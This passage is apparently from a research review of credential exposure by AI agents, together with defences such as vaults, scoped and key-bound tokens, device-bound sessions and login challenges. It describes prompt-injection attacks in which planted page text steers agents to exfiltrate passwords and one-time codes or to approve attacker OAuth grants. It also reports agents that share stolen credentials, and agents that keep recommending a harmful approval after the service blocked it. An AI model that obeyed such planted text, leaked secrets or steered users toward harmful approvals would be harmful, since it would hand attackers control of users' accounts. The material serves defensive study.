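Repeated attempts help an agent when there is an undiscovered way in, but not when the service correctly refuses every request. The agent with the narrow server credential, for example, could not gain more access by repeating its requests. Failed attempts also leave evidence. Hugging Face detected the intrusion partly with AI tools, and used them to analyse the log in hours rather than the usual days.

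### Scale

The agents at Hugging Face took 17,600 actions over four to five days, an average of two or three a minute, which is slow for software. An ordinary script could have sent requests much faster, but it could not have worked out what to try after each unexpected result.

Forlini reports that METR and Redwood Research identified 1,200 agents that used the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. If the company's log covers the same activity, the average is only about 25 actions per agent.

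The agents also shared what they found. The one that discovered the 14 users' credentials posted them on the message board for the others, and agents in separate tests later reused a credential for Hugging Face's internal systems. An account access graph can represent this sharing by combining the starting sets of all the agents. If one agent has found an account's password and another has found the seed for its second factor, they can get in only by combining the two, so calculating each agent's reach separately would miss that account.

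Connections between agents could matter to an organisation that runs many of them, each with access to a different folder or mailbox. Giving each agent fewer credentials helps only if the agents cannot pass those credentials to one another, including through a shared storage system not intended for messages.

Human attackers can share credentials too, and people still direct many attacks that use agents. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* describes attacks that are faster and larger but have the same objectives, and that typically still involve a person. A human operator guided the agents at important points in the campaign against more than 200 organisations. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that used the tool to speed up their existing methods, including attacks on credentials.

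These accounts show that agents can carry out long intrusions quickly and in parallel. We can't tell from them how much more an attacker can now reach with a typical stolen credential, because none compares agents with human intruders on the same targets. Some also come from companies that sell security products, and unusually fast attacks are more likely to attract attention.

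## Surveys and experiments on what agents hold and leak

Incident reports cannot show how common such cases are, so researchers have surveyed tools and add-ons published for agents to see which credentials these use or expose. Researchers have also planted text on test pages and counted the agents' responses.

### Keys for MCP servers

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports that about 88% of MCP servers need credentials, 53% rely on static API keys or access tokens, and only 8.5% use OAuth. Skverer works for Astrix, which sells credential management for AI agents.

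The figures come from a search that found 5,205 GitHub repositories. A language model read each repository's README file, the page that introduces a project, but not its code. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, so the percentages describe roughly 3,600 servers, not the 5,200 in the headline.

The model also failed to identify the type of credential for 26.4% of servers. If all of these used OAuth, OAuth's share would rise to about 35%, still well below the 53% for static credentials. If they all used static credentials, the static share would rise to about 79%. The finding that static credentials are more common than OAuth is therefore fairly safe, but the exact shares are uncertain. Skverer also warns that the model was probably wrong about whether some servers needed credentials at all.

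Of the servers that use API keys, 79% get the key from an environment variable, which users often set in a configuration file. The survey could not distinguish servers that only read data from those that also change it, so it does not show what the keys permit.

MCP has supported OAuth since March 2025, but many tools ask for long-lived API keys instead because some of the services people want to connect don't offer OAuth, according to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025).

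Some users publish their configuration files along with their code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files that were public on GitHub in 2025. GitGuardian confirmed that 2,117 of these, or 8.8%, worked when it found them. The true share may be higher, because GitGuardian cannot test every type of secret. Official setup guides add to the problem by showing users how to put keys directly into these files.

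Some of the working secrets would be worth far more to a thief than others. GitGuardian found that about 34% were keys for three web search and scraping services, which a thief could use to run searches at the owner's expense. Another 14%, or nearly 300, were database connection strings, which may let a thief read or change everything in the database.

### Secrets on private machines and in workspaces

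Data from the second wave of the Shai-Hulud worm gives a better idea than public files do of what an agent could find on a private machine. GitGuardian analysed the 33,185 unique secrets that the worm collected and found that at least 3,760 still worked, or about one for every two infected machines. About 30% of the machines held more than ten secrets, and 5% held more than 100.

Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files, build outputs and tool caches. Moving a key out of one configuration file may therefore do little to hide it from an agent that can search the whole disk.

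An agent with access only to a company's code or internal messages could also find secrets. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal code repositories it studied, compared with 5.6% of public ones. About 28% of the leaks it recorded inside companies were entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where people often paste credentials while fixing urgent problems.

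The workspaces of personal agents can hold secrets that give broad access. In early 2026, GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in public workspaces of the agent OpenClaw. One gave access to all of a healthcare company's internal documentation, and another gave full control of a group of servers at a financial technology company. GitGuardian presumably chose these examples because they were serious, so they are weak evidence of how much access a typical secret gives.

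Agents can also leak secrets in the code they write. In 2025, 3.2% of public code changes made with Claude Code contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public changes. The Claude Code changes were about twice as long for much of the year, which could explain much of the difference. By December, their leak rate had fallen to about that of changes made by people alone.

### Leaks through agent skills

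A skill is a package of written instructions, usually with some code, that gives an agent a new ability. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied a random 10% of the 170,226 skills on one marketplace in February 2026. They narrowed the 17,022 skills in four stages:

1. A keyword search found possible references to credentials in 8,679 skills.
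2. Automated analysis of the instructions and code reduced these to 3,156 candidates.
3. The researchers ran each candidate in an isolated environment with fake credentials, three times on an ordinary task and three times with planted text. This left 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously.
4. Three researchers compared each skill's behaviour with its documentation and confirmed leaks in 520.

Only 6% of the skills that matched a keyword leaked credentials, so a scan that stopped after the first stage would have overstated the number of leaking skills about 17 times. Pattern matching can also miss credentials in unfamiliar formats, so the count of 520 leaking skills is probably a little low. Scaled up to the whole marketplace, that count would mean about 5,200 leaking skills, or 3.1% of the total. The study counted published skills without weighting them by use, so the share of users affected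 could be quite different.

Most of the leaks came from careless developers. A skill can appear in more than one row of the table.

| Type of leak | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Careless: printing credentials in logs or other output | 1,007 | 352 |
| Careless: writing credentials into code, documentation or settings | 249 | 107 |
| Careless: passing credentials insecurely, such as on a command line | 110 | 77 |
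| Careless: leaving credentials in temporary or history files | 5 | 5 |
| Malicious: six patterns, including theft of credentials and remote control | 337 | 83 |

Developers often print credentials when testing a program, and the output normally stays on their screen. An agent's software, however, passes that output to the model. The credential then becomes part of the agent's working text, and an attacker could try to extract it through text planted on a page the agent reads later. Kenney and colleagues warned about this kind of spread.

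Credentials appeared in printed output in 394 of the 520 skills, while only 68 skills sent them to an attacker. For most of the skills, a "leak" therefore means that the credential ended up somewhere it should not have been, and an outsider would still need a way to get it out.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, 283 of the 520 skills leaked credentials in at least two of the three ordinary runs. The other 237 leaked in at most one ordinary run but did leak when the researchers planted text, so their risk depends much more on whether an attacker can reach the agent. These results support a lower figure than the 466 skills the researchers describe as leaking during normal use.

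About 72% of the skills with credentials written into them showed signs that an AI assistant had helped write the code. This does not show that AI assistants made the mistake more likely, because there is no comparable figure for other skills.

The marketplace removed all 83 malicious skills after the researchers reported them, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases of skills containing credentials. But people had already copied many of these skills, and the same credentials remained in more than 50 copies. The owners would have to revoke the credentials, because deleting them from the original skills does not change the copies.

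### Three quantities in an attack on an agent

Surveys of this kind show what an agent could read. Whether an outsider then gets into an account depends on three further quantities, which accounts of agent attacks often run together:

- how often planted text steers the agent into doing something its user did not ask for
- what the agent then reads, such as a key or a reset code
- what that opens, given the credential's scope, whether it still works and what else the service checks

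The chance that one attempt gets someone into an account is

P(steered) × P(reads a credential, if steered) × P(the credential opens an account, if read)

Suppose planted text steers an agent 90% of the time, the agent reads a credential in half of those cases, and one in ten credentials gives access to an account. The attacker then gets into an account in 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 4.5% of attempts. These values are invented, but they show how far a reported "success rate" of 90% could be from the rate of account takeover. The formula also leaves out how far the attacker can get from the first account, which depends on how accounts connect in the access graph.

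### Planted comments on a web page

In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) built a travel website, planted comments on it and asked agents to do harmless tasks such as summarising a page. The comments presented the attacker's instructions as a helpful part of the user's task.

The four agents tested had very different access. Do Browser ran inside the user's own browser, with its open sessions. Browser Use opened a fresh browser without the user's logins but could read files on the computer. OpenOperator and OpenAI's Operator ran on remote machines, although Operator could keep some logins between sessions.

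The researchers demonstrated nine kinds of attack. Do Browser revealed a Facebook password that the browser had filled in, then sent it to the researchers' server. In another test, Do Browser joined a video meeting with the camera and microphone on. Browser Use sent the contents of a local system file to the researchers.

The paper's success rates come from 20 trials of each attack on each model, and they apply only to Browser Use, one of the four agents. Stealing files and posting on social media worked 80% to 100% of the time, and sending the agent to another site or disrupting its task worked 90% to 100% of the time. The researchers sometimes reworded the planted text to suit a model, so these rates are for an attacker who can practise on the same agent first. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now several generations old.

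Operator asked the user to confirm many sensitive actions, and Shapira and colleagues had much more difficulty getting it to perform them. Operator still posted an embarrassing comment when the user had asked it to handle the whole task alone. The researchers proposed further defences, such as a second model that compares each action with the user's original request, but did not test them.

The experiment measured steering well for one agent. The researchers chose what the agent should read, so the experiment does not show how often a steered agent would come across a useful credential. They used test accounts and did not measure how far someone could get with the stolen password.

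### Brave's demonstration with a one-time code

In August 2025, the browser maker Brave demonstrated a more direct route to an account. A user asked Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to summarise a public page. Instructions in a comment on the page led the agent to open the user's mailbox, read a one-time password and post it where the attacker could see it (Hossen, *The Agent Clicks Approve*, 2026). *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) adds that an attacker could hide such instructions from users viewing the page.

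Such a code could be useful at another service, as the audits of recovery flows showed. The demonstration shows an agent fetching a credential unrelated to its task, but it does not measure a rate for any of the three quantities.

Vardanyan, who runs a company that makes browser agents, argues that filters for suspicious text make such an attack less likely but don't rule it out, and recommends fixed limits in the agent's software instead. Comet has since gained newer models, but planted text could still steer it in 2026 tests.

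### Carrying data from one site to another

Browsers have long used the same-origin policy to stop a script on one website from reading data on another. An origin is the combination of a page's protocol, host name and port number. An agent can get around the policy without breaking into anything, because it can read a page on one site and type the content into another.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured how often text planted on one site got an agent to reveal private information from another. In each run, the user first gave the agent a task involving private information on one site, such as a mailbox or bank. The agent then went to a second site, where the researchers had planted text asking for that information. They used imitations of ten kinds of private site and five kinds of public site, giving 50 combinations.

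The researchers tested three open-source systems 100 times on each combination. Comet and OpenAI's browser Atlas needed manual work, so each got only three runs, with Comet tested on three different models. The researchers counted a run as a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the information the attacker wanted.

How often information leaked depended heavily on the second site. With GPT-5.4, the open-source browser BrowserOS copied information from the mailbox to an imitation Reddit page in 28% of runs and to an imitation Google form in every run. Forms normally ask for information, so a request for private details may look less out of place there. When the researchers used a language model to improve the planted text, the Reddit figure rose to 68%.

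The commercial browsers were not clearly safer. Across all runs that started from a mailbox, Comet copied the information in 31 of 45 and Atlas in 12 of 15. There were too few runs to tell which browser is better, but enough to show that the problem was not limited to research software.

Even the 28% rate would matter to someone whose agent reads many such pages. By the same calculation as for repeated attempts, at least one of five would succeed about 81% of the time.

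Some leaks happened without an attacker. When a page displayed another site's content in a frame and the user asked BrowserOS to summarize everything on the page in a text box, it copied the private information every time. It never did so when it visited the two sites one after the other with no planted text.

The agent had read the private information for its user before it reached the planted text, so the study measured steering and copying but not whether the agent would search for a credential, as Comet did in Brave's demonstration. The imitation mailboxes contained receipts, account notices and travel details, but the researchers did not test what an outsider could access with them.

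### Defences inside the browser

Wang, Chen and colleagues built SOPGuard, a defence that labels everything an agent reads with its source site. If the agent summarises or combines information, the model works out which labels the new text should carry. When the agent is about to type text from one site into another, SOPGuard stops it and asks the user.

This reduced the violation rate to zero in the researchers' tests. It increased running time by 2% to 6% and did not detectably reduce the agent's performance. The violation rate rose slightly when the researchers planted text designed to confuse the labelling.

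The zero means the browser asked the user each time, because the researchers don't count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it. They did not test how often real users would approve a harmful transfer. SOPGuard checks when the agent types into a page, so data could presumably still leave in the web address of a page the agent opens.

Detecting planted text in advance worked less well. None of the five detectors the researchers tried had both few missed attacks and few false alarms. One missed at most 1% of the pages with planted text but flagged between 6% and 44% of harmless pages, depending on the type of site. Users who see that many false warnings may start to ignore them.

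### A reading task that ends in an access grant

An attacker may be able to gain access to an account without the agent leaking anything. In Hossen's main experiment, the user asked an agent to summarise a page. A two-sentence note on the page presented an access request as something the agent had to clear before continuing. The agent followed a link to the request and approved it, which gave an outside application access to the user's account.

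Hossen tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 in June 2026, using the Browser Use software. The note used in the experiment contained no instruction to ignore the agent's task. In a second version, the agent had to complete some setup work, and the page gave an outside address where the service would send the account's billing events from then on.

| Condition | Runs with an unauthorised approval or address |
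|---|---|
| Planted note, no defence | 73 of 73 |
| Same task with a harmless note | 0 of 92 |
| Planted note, with a written rule telling the model to approve only what the user requested | 7 of 10 |
| Same rule, on pages whose labels gave away which party was untrusted | 1 of 10 |
| Planted note, with the service checking each request against the user's task | 0 of 70 |

The 73 runs used one note for each of the two tasks, so they do not show that every such note would work. In a smaller test, the older model GPT-5.4 approved access in 4 of 10 runs. A less direct note in small print worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in 4 of 10 runs and on GPT-5.4 in none.

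The written rule looked much stronger on pages that labelled the attacker's text as untrusted. Real attackers would not add such labels, so the 7 in 10 result is more relevant. That result comes from only ten runs, so its margin of error is wide, from 35% to 93% by Hossen's calculation.

The service's check blocked the unauthorised request in all 70 runs, although the agents still sent it every time. It also allowed all 73 requests that the user's task had named. However, the check needs a reliable list of what each task authorises. In the experiment, the service received this list directly or from a simple program that recognised only two forms of request. A real service would also need to know that an agent was using the account.

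In 49 of the 53 runs in which the service blocked an access approval, the agent told the user in its summary to approve the request as a next step. Blocking the approval therefore did not remove the danger completely, since a user who trusted the summary might have approved the request.

### Why an access grant breaks the read-only assumption

An agent given a read-only task can do more harm than revealing what it reads. In Hossen's experiment, the agent had such a task but could still click in a browser where the user was logged in. With a real OAuth service, approving an outside application's request would let that application obtain its own token.

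The application chooses the scope it requests, so an agent that has read only one page could grant the attacker access to a whole mailbox. That access can continue after the agent has finished, and changing the password may not end it. No secret appears in the agent's working text, so a filter that looks for leaked keys would find nothing.

Approving the attacker's application adds an arrow from that application to the user's account in an account access graph, so an analyst who calculated the agent's reach before the task would have missed it. An agent that can only view pages could not press the approval button, so the agent's reach is limited by its tools and the open session rather than by the wording of the task.

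Hossen's test server recorded approvals but did not issue tokens. It also did not ask for another login or an administrator's approval, as some real services do for sensitive access. The experiment therefore shows that an agent would approve the grant, but not how much access the grant would give at a real service.

### Which quantities each study measured

| Study | How often planted text steered the agent | What the agent then read | What that opened |
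|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer, MCP servers | Not studied | No agent; types of credentials that servers expect | Not studied |
| GitGuardian, MCP files | Not studied | No agent; 24,008 secrets in public files | 2,117 secrets worked; no test of what they permitted |
| Chen and colleagues, skills | How many skills leaked with planted text, but no rate per attack | Fake credentials that the researchers supplied | Not studied |
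| Shapira and colleagues | 80–100% for Browser Use | A file that the researchers chose | Not measured |
| Brave | One demonstration | A one-time code in a mailbox | No count of accounts |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | Up to 100%, depending on the sites and model | Private information the agent already had from an earlier task | Not measured |
| Hossen | 73 of 73 without a defence | A web page; the attack needed no credential | Approved access, but no working token |

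Multiplying figures from different rows is not a valid way to fill the gaps. Hossen's 100% times GitGuardian's 8.8%, for example, is not the chance that a steered agent leaks a working key, because the 8.8% describes files that people had published, some of them long after the keys had stopped working. A user's own configuration file is probably much more likely to contain a working key, because the agent needs it to do its job.

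An experiment could measure all three quantities together by giving an agent a mailbox linked to the researchers' own accounts at real services. The researchers would plant text, record which messages the agent read and leaked, and then try to enter the accounts using only those messages. Audits of recovery flows have already used this last step, but none of these studies combined it with a test of an agent.

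## Evidence on measures that limit reach

An intruder usually needs a secret the agent can read, a service that accepts a copy of it, and enough time to use it to get from an agent into an account. Measures exist against each of these, and the evidence for them ranges from Google's login records to a design that has not yet been fully implemented.

### A vault that makes the call

A vault is a separate service that stores credentials and uses them on the agent's behalf. Kenney and colleagues describe one made by the company they work for, Corvic. A request goes through these steps:

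1. The agent sees a list of connectors, each of which stands for one outside service, and picks one by name.
2. The agent writes its request without a credential.
3. Outside the agent's environment, the vault adds the credential, but only if the request is going to the address configured for that connector.
4. The service answers, and the agent receives the answer but never the credential.

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested this with two connectors, one for GitHub and one for FRED, a source of economic data. They ran 16 checks, having decided beforehand what a secure result would be for each, and all 16 gave that result. The GitHub request worked even though the code that sent it held no credential. They found no credential in 20 environment variables, in 12 places where programs commonly store them, or in the request as the code had prepared it. They also sent requests to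 three sites that repeat back whatever they receive, and no credential appeared in the replies.

The FRED connector failed because it put the key in the request's header, whereas FRED requires it in the web address. Nothing leaked, but an agent could not have done its work, so somebody has to set up each connector correctly.

This was a small functional test by the vendor. The researchers ran test code, not an agent under attack, and did not cover redirects, token renewal or browser tools. They also rated eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale of one to five. The score for an agent finding credentials in its environment fell from 20 to 4, the score for prompt injection from 25 to 12, and the score for a connector with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. The scores are judgements, but the pattern makes sense because a vault does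 not change what a credential permits.

A vault also does little to protect secrets in the content an agent retrieves. It can hide a mailbox's token from the agent, but the agent still receives the mail, including any reset codes. Because a vault stores many credentials in one place, as Drift did, a break-in there could be worse than a leak from one agent.

### Narrowing what the agent may request

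An agent that never sees a secret can still ask the vault to do something harmful. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) tested how much it helps to narrow an agent's credentials. In each of 128 invented tasks involving files, calendars, mail and payments, the agent read planted text meant to make it do something outside that task.

A language model may make different requests on separate runs by chance, and these differences could be mistaken for an effect of the credential. Hagverdiyev therefore recorded each request once and submitted it unchanged with four kinds of credential: a broad bearer token, a token scoped to the task, a scoped token that was also key-bound, and a scoped token with an external program checking each request.

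| Model | Requests outside the task | Carried out with the broad token | Carried out with any scoped token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 (35.5% of all decisions) | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 (37.8%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 (36.7%) | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 (10.4%) | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 (8.9%) | 0 |

Of the 2,054 requests outside the task, 405 failed even with the broad token, so stopping those can't be counted as a benefit of the scoped tokens. The models were small enough to run on a personal computer, and larger models may make harmful requests more or less often. But a scoped token should block the same request whichever model sends it.

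The zeros are less surprising than they look, because Hagverdiyev wrote the list of permitted actions for every task by hand, and a working check with a correct list refuses everything else. The checks also allowed all 2,463 permitted tool requests. After a refusal, the models got one more try and continued safely in 54% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Hagverdiyev did not test whether they finished the task correctly.

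A smaller test used six tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark. Attacks using planted text succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and in none with narrow ones. The agents completed the user's task in 5 runs with broad permissions and 6 with narrow ones, so narrowing permissions did no visible harm, but the agents were not very useful to begin with.

In real use, a person or a program has to write the list, and the list has to be precise. In one of Hossen's tests, the user's task named one account and the page requested access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve access to the second account in all five runs, and the service blocked it only because the list specified the account as well as the application. GPT-5.5 did not attempt this in any of its eight runs.

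Requiring precision makes an agent somewhat less convenient to use. Hossen's check would refuse a vague task, such as completing any pending setup, even if the address on the page were legitimate, and the user would have to repeat the task with the address included. A narrow scope also cannot prevent misuse of access that the task needs, such as access to all of a user's mail.

### Key-bound tokens

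A scoped token still works for anyone who copies it, unless it is also bound to a cryptographic key. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) is a common way to do this in OAuth. The application creates a public and a private key, and the token contains a fingerprint of the public key. With each request, the application uses the private key to sign a short proof that includes the web address, the time, a one-time identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The service checks the signature and rejects any proof it has seen before.

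Hagverdiyev tested this in eight situations, including a stolen token without the key, a token with the wrong key and a replayed proof. The service responded correctly each time. The main experiment could not show a further benefit against harmful requests from the agent itself, because limiting scope alone had already reduced these to zero. Such a benefit is unlikely anyway, because the agent's own software signs whatever the agent requests.

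The protection also depends on where the private key is stored. If a company like Drift kept its private keys on the same servers as its customers' tokens, an intruder might copy both. Hardware that never releases the key would prevent an intruder from copying it, although an intruder who controls the server might still be able to use the key from there.

Few agent connections probably use key-bound tokens so far. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet. About 41% required no credential, 29% used static tokens or API keys, and 30% used OAuth. The study did not count key-bound tokens, but DPoP is an extension of OAuth, so DPoP's share cannot be much above 30% and is probably far lower.

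OAuth does not guarantee a secure login either. Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they could fully test. Many of the flaws could lead to leaks or account takeover, so binding the token would still leave attackers other ways in.

### Device-bound sessions

Device-bound sessions apply the same idea to browser cookies. When the user logs in, the browser creates a key pair in the computer's secure hardware, and the private key cannot leave that hardware. The website issues cookies that expire quickly. To get a new one, the browser must prove that it holds the private key, so a thief can use a copied cookie only until it expires.

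Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, argue that software alone cannot reliably stop malware with access to a computer from copying cookies, so it is better to make the copies useless. They report field evidence that Google saw a "significant reduction in session theft" on protected sessions, but they give no figure and do not describe the comparison, so it is hard to tell how large the effect was.

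Adoption of Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) is recent and incomplete. Chrome began rolling it out with version 145 on Windows and version 147 on macOS, according to Helme's *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*. Google Workspace users on Windows have had it by default since May 2026, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Microsoft also ran a trial in Edge, which its *Device Bound Session Credentials* page lists as expiring in October 2025.

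The best public figure on adoption of Device Bound Session Credentials comes from Report URI, a security monitoring service. Helme (2026), in *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, writes that the service has offered the feature at every login since 1 September 2026 and that 67.7% of active sessions use it. Most of Report URI's users are developers and security professionals, so the share at an ordinary website could be quite different. The figure also measures browser support and doesn't show how many thefts the feature prevented.

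The remaining third of sessions use ordinary cookies. This fallback avoids locking people out but leaves them with the old risk. Users see no prompts, so the website does most of the work. Report URI took just under four months to go from the first code to full rollout, and has published its code for others to use.

Vercel's 2026 breach began with a stolen OAuth token, and the company started adding device-bound sessions that November. Zorz (2026), in *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews*, reports that the rollout is slow because connected OAuth applications created many special cases. Vercel is also working on DPoP for its command-line tool. Device-bound sessions alone would not have stopped the intruder's first step, because the stolen token was not a browser cookie.

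Single sign-on is another gap. Google is still developing a way to bind a service's session to the same key as the identity provider's session. Until that is ready, a thief who can't use the identity provider's cookie may still find an unprotected one for a service.

Device binding can stop an outsider from continuing a session on another device with cookies the agent has leaked. It does not restrict an agent that works inside the user's browser. The browser proves possession of the key automatically, so the agent can keep using every open session.

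### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's *Agent Authenticator*, from November 2026, combines several of these measures. It would give agents something like a passkey. A separate program, the authenticator, would hold the keys and decide what to sign:

1. Secure hardware creates a different key for each agent and each service.
2. The user reads a plain-language statement of what the agent may do, called a mandate, and signs it with their own passkey. The mandate lists the permitted services and actions, an expiry date, and the actions that need fresh approval.
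3. When the agent wants to act, the authenticator checks the mandate. The software that runs the agent supplies the service's address, so planted text cannot trick the model into naming a false one.
4. If the action needs approval, the user sees a summary on their phone and approves that one action with their passkey.
5. The service checks the signatures and issues a short-lived, key-bound token.

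An agent can pass a task to another agent only if the mandate allows it, and the second agent's mandate must be at least as narrow.

Ganesan applied the design to five real incidents and concluded that it would have contained two and blocked three, including the tampered Nx packages and the Shai-Hulud worm. These conclusions are judgements based on incident reports. Ganesan states that no full implementation exists yet, so there are no measurements of speed, usability or security.

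The design also has weaknesses that an implementation might not fix. Most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program asked for a signature, so malicious code on the same computer might be able to request one. Services would also have to accept the new signatures. For those that do not, the authenticator would fetch ordinary tokens and hide them from the model.

Approvals take up the user's time, and Ganesan warns that people may stop reading them carefully. The design tries to limit the number of requests by requiring approval only for actions listed in the mandate. A short list lets the agent do more without approval, while a long one interrupts the user more often, and nobody has measured what length works best. The agent may also influence the user's decision. In Hossen's experiment, the agent usually kept recommending the harmful approval after the service had blocked it.

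### Challenges at login and recovery

Services can also make a stolen password or reset code less useful by asking for more proof when a login or recovery attempt looks suspicious. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) measured how well these challenges worked at Google. The study provides the strongest field evidence for any of the measures here, covering more than 350,000 hijacking attempts, mostly from 2018, and 1.2 million challenges shown mostly to the real account owners.

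The researchers counted an attack as prevented if the attacker failed the challenge, skipped it or gave up. They applied the same rule to owners, so an owner who abandoned the login counted as not passing. The table shows some of the 14 types of challenge.

| Challenge | Phishing attempts stopped | Targeted attacks stopped | Owners who passed at login, on a familiar device or network | Owners who passed during recovery |
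|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap a prompt on a phone | 99% | 90% | 35% | 55% |
| Enter a code from a text message | 96% | 76% | 45% | 42% |
| Enter a code sent to a backup mailbox | 92% | Too few cases | 22% | 22% |
| Answer a security question | 93% | Too few cases | 37% | 22% |
| Name the recovery email address | 68% | 79% | 48% | Not reported |
| Name the phone number on file | 26% | 50% | 64% | 61% |
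| Name the last login location | 10% | Too few cases | 62% | Not reported |

The figures for targeted attacks come from only 453 challenges, and the margins of error are wide for challenges that ask the user to name an address or phone number. Automated bots failed every challenge in the sample that required a device or a backup mailbox.

The login figures for owners overstate how hard the challenges were, because Google showed them in an experiment that let people skip them after five seconds. Among owners who entered a code from a text message, 98% got it right. Overall, 52% of legitimate users failed to sign in when challenged, but more than 97% got into their account within a short time. Google (2019) also reports that in one experiment, 38% of users did not have their phone with them when challenged, and another 34% could not recall their secondary email address. Asking for these proofs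 at every login would therefore lock out many people.

How well a login challenge stops an agent depends mainly on whether the agent can already see the proof it requires. Codes sent to a backup mailbox stopped 92% of phishing attempts, but they would not stop an agent that reads that mailbox. Doerfler and colleagues suspect that some of the phishers who passed this challenge also had access to the backup mailbox. A code sent by text message offers little protection if the agent's computer displays the message. A prompt that requires a tap on a separate phone should protect better, although the study did not include agents.

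Challenges also appear only when a login looks suspicious. Every challenge in the phishing sample followed a login from a country new to that account, so challenges mainly limit outsiders who receive what the agent leaks.

Google chose the strongest challenge available for each account, and an attacker who failed it could not switch to a weaker type. This complicates the graph studies' rule that an account is only as strong as its weakest recovery route. A weak backup mailbox might be less of a risk if the account also had a phone, because Google would ask for the phone instead.

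Later audits do not update these success rates. The 2024 tests of 50 major sites, for example, recorded which proofs each site required but not how often real hijackers got past them. Google's figures are about eight years old and predate both passkeys on Google accounts and agents that can read a mailbox.

### Separate accounts for agents

The user could also give the agent its own mailbox or account, forward only the messages it needs, and keep the agent out of the main mailbox, which receives reset codes. In an account access graph, this removes the arrow from the agent to the main mailbox, and with it the agent's access to all the recovery routes that start there.

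Support for separate accounts consists almost entirely of design arguments. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate identities for reading and writing, and prefer permissions tied to one user over a shared administrator token. Ganesan mentions commercial products that register agents in a company's directory under their own names, each with a person responsible for it. Neither these sources nor the studies of personal accounts report a test of whether separate accounts reduce reach.

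Some related results suggest that giving an agent its own mailbox, separate from the user's, could limit its reach. In the Los Alamos simulations, restricting where each credential was stored confined intrusions to small groups of machines. At Hugging Face, the limits on a narrowly scoped credential held despite the agents' repeated attempts to get past them. But both cases involved company networks. In a personal setup, the separation could easily fail if the agent's new mailbox became the recovery address for an old account, or if the user forwarded all their mail to it for convenience.

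An agent that cannot search the user's main mailbox is less useful, because it cannot find an old booking or notice an urgent message there. A filter that forwards everything except reset codes would preserve more of the agent's usefulness, but it would have to recognise the codes of every service the user has joined. Researchers could get a first estimate of the benefit by removing the agent's access to the main mailbox from graphs they have already drawn and recalculating its reach. This would not show how many people would continue to keep the agent out of their main mailbox.

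### Shorter lifetimes and faster revocation

If a copy of a token has already leaked, the remaining option is to shorten how long it works. A token that leaks at a random moment has, on average, half its lifetime left. With an eight-hour token, a thief would have about four hours, far more than the five minutes that one ARTEX intrusion needed. To bring the average below five minutes, the token would have to last less than ten minutes.

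Such short lifetimes are practical only if software renews the token automatically, and a thief will then target the credential used for renewal. Device-bound sessions counter this by requiring the hardware key at each renewal. The alternative is rotating refresh tokens, which reveal a theft only when someone reuses an old one. *NEBULA* (2026) describes a design for rotating refresh tokens that avoids managing keys on the user's device.

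How quickly an issuer can revoke a token depends on how services check it. Some tokens contain a signature and all the information a service needs, so the service can accept them without contacting the issuer. This is efficient, but nobody can revoke such a token immediately. *NEBULA* instead uses random strings that mean nothing without the issuer's records. The issuer can revoke one by changing its record, but every check requires a lookup.

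Agents' tasks can run for hours or days, which creates pressure for longer-lasting access. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry group that hosts MCP, says the July 2026 version of the protocol describes how applications can request refresh tokens. That version also directs applications to keep the permissions they already requested when they ask for more. This spares the user repeated approvals, but an agent's permissions may grow during a long task and stay broad after it no longer needs them.

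Revoking one token also leaves open the sessions that an intruder has started with it at other services. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals standards, finished in 2025, address this by letting one service notify others that a session or credential is no longer safe, so they can end their own sessions. In Ganesan's design, a revocation at the identity provider would also destroy the agent's keys.

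This works only at services that are set up to receive the signals, and Ganesan reports no measurements of how quickly those services act. A false alarm could log the user out of many services at once and stop an agent halfway through a task. The signal also has to arrive before the intruder copies the data. In the Drift theft, Salesloft revoked access only after the intruder had copied Cloudflare's data.
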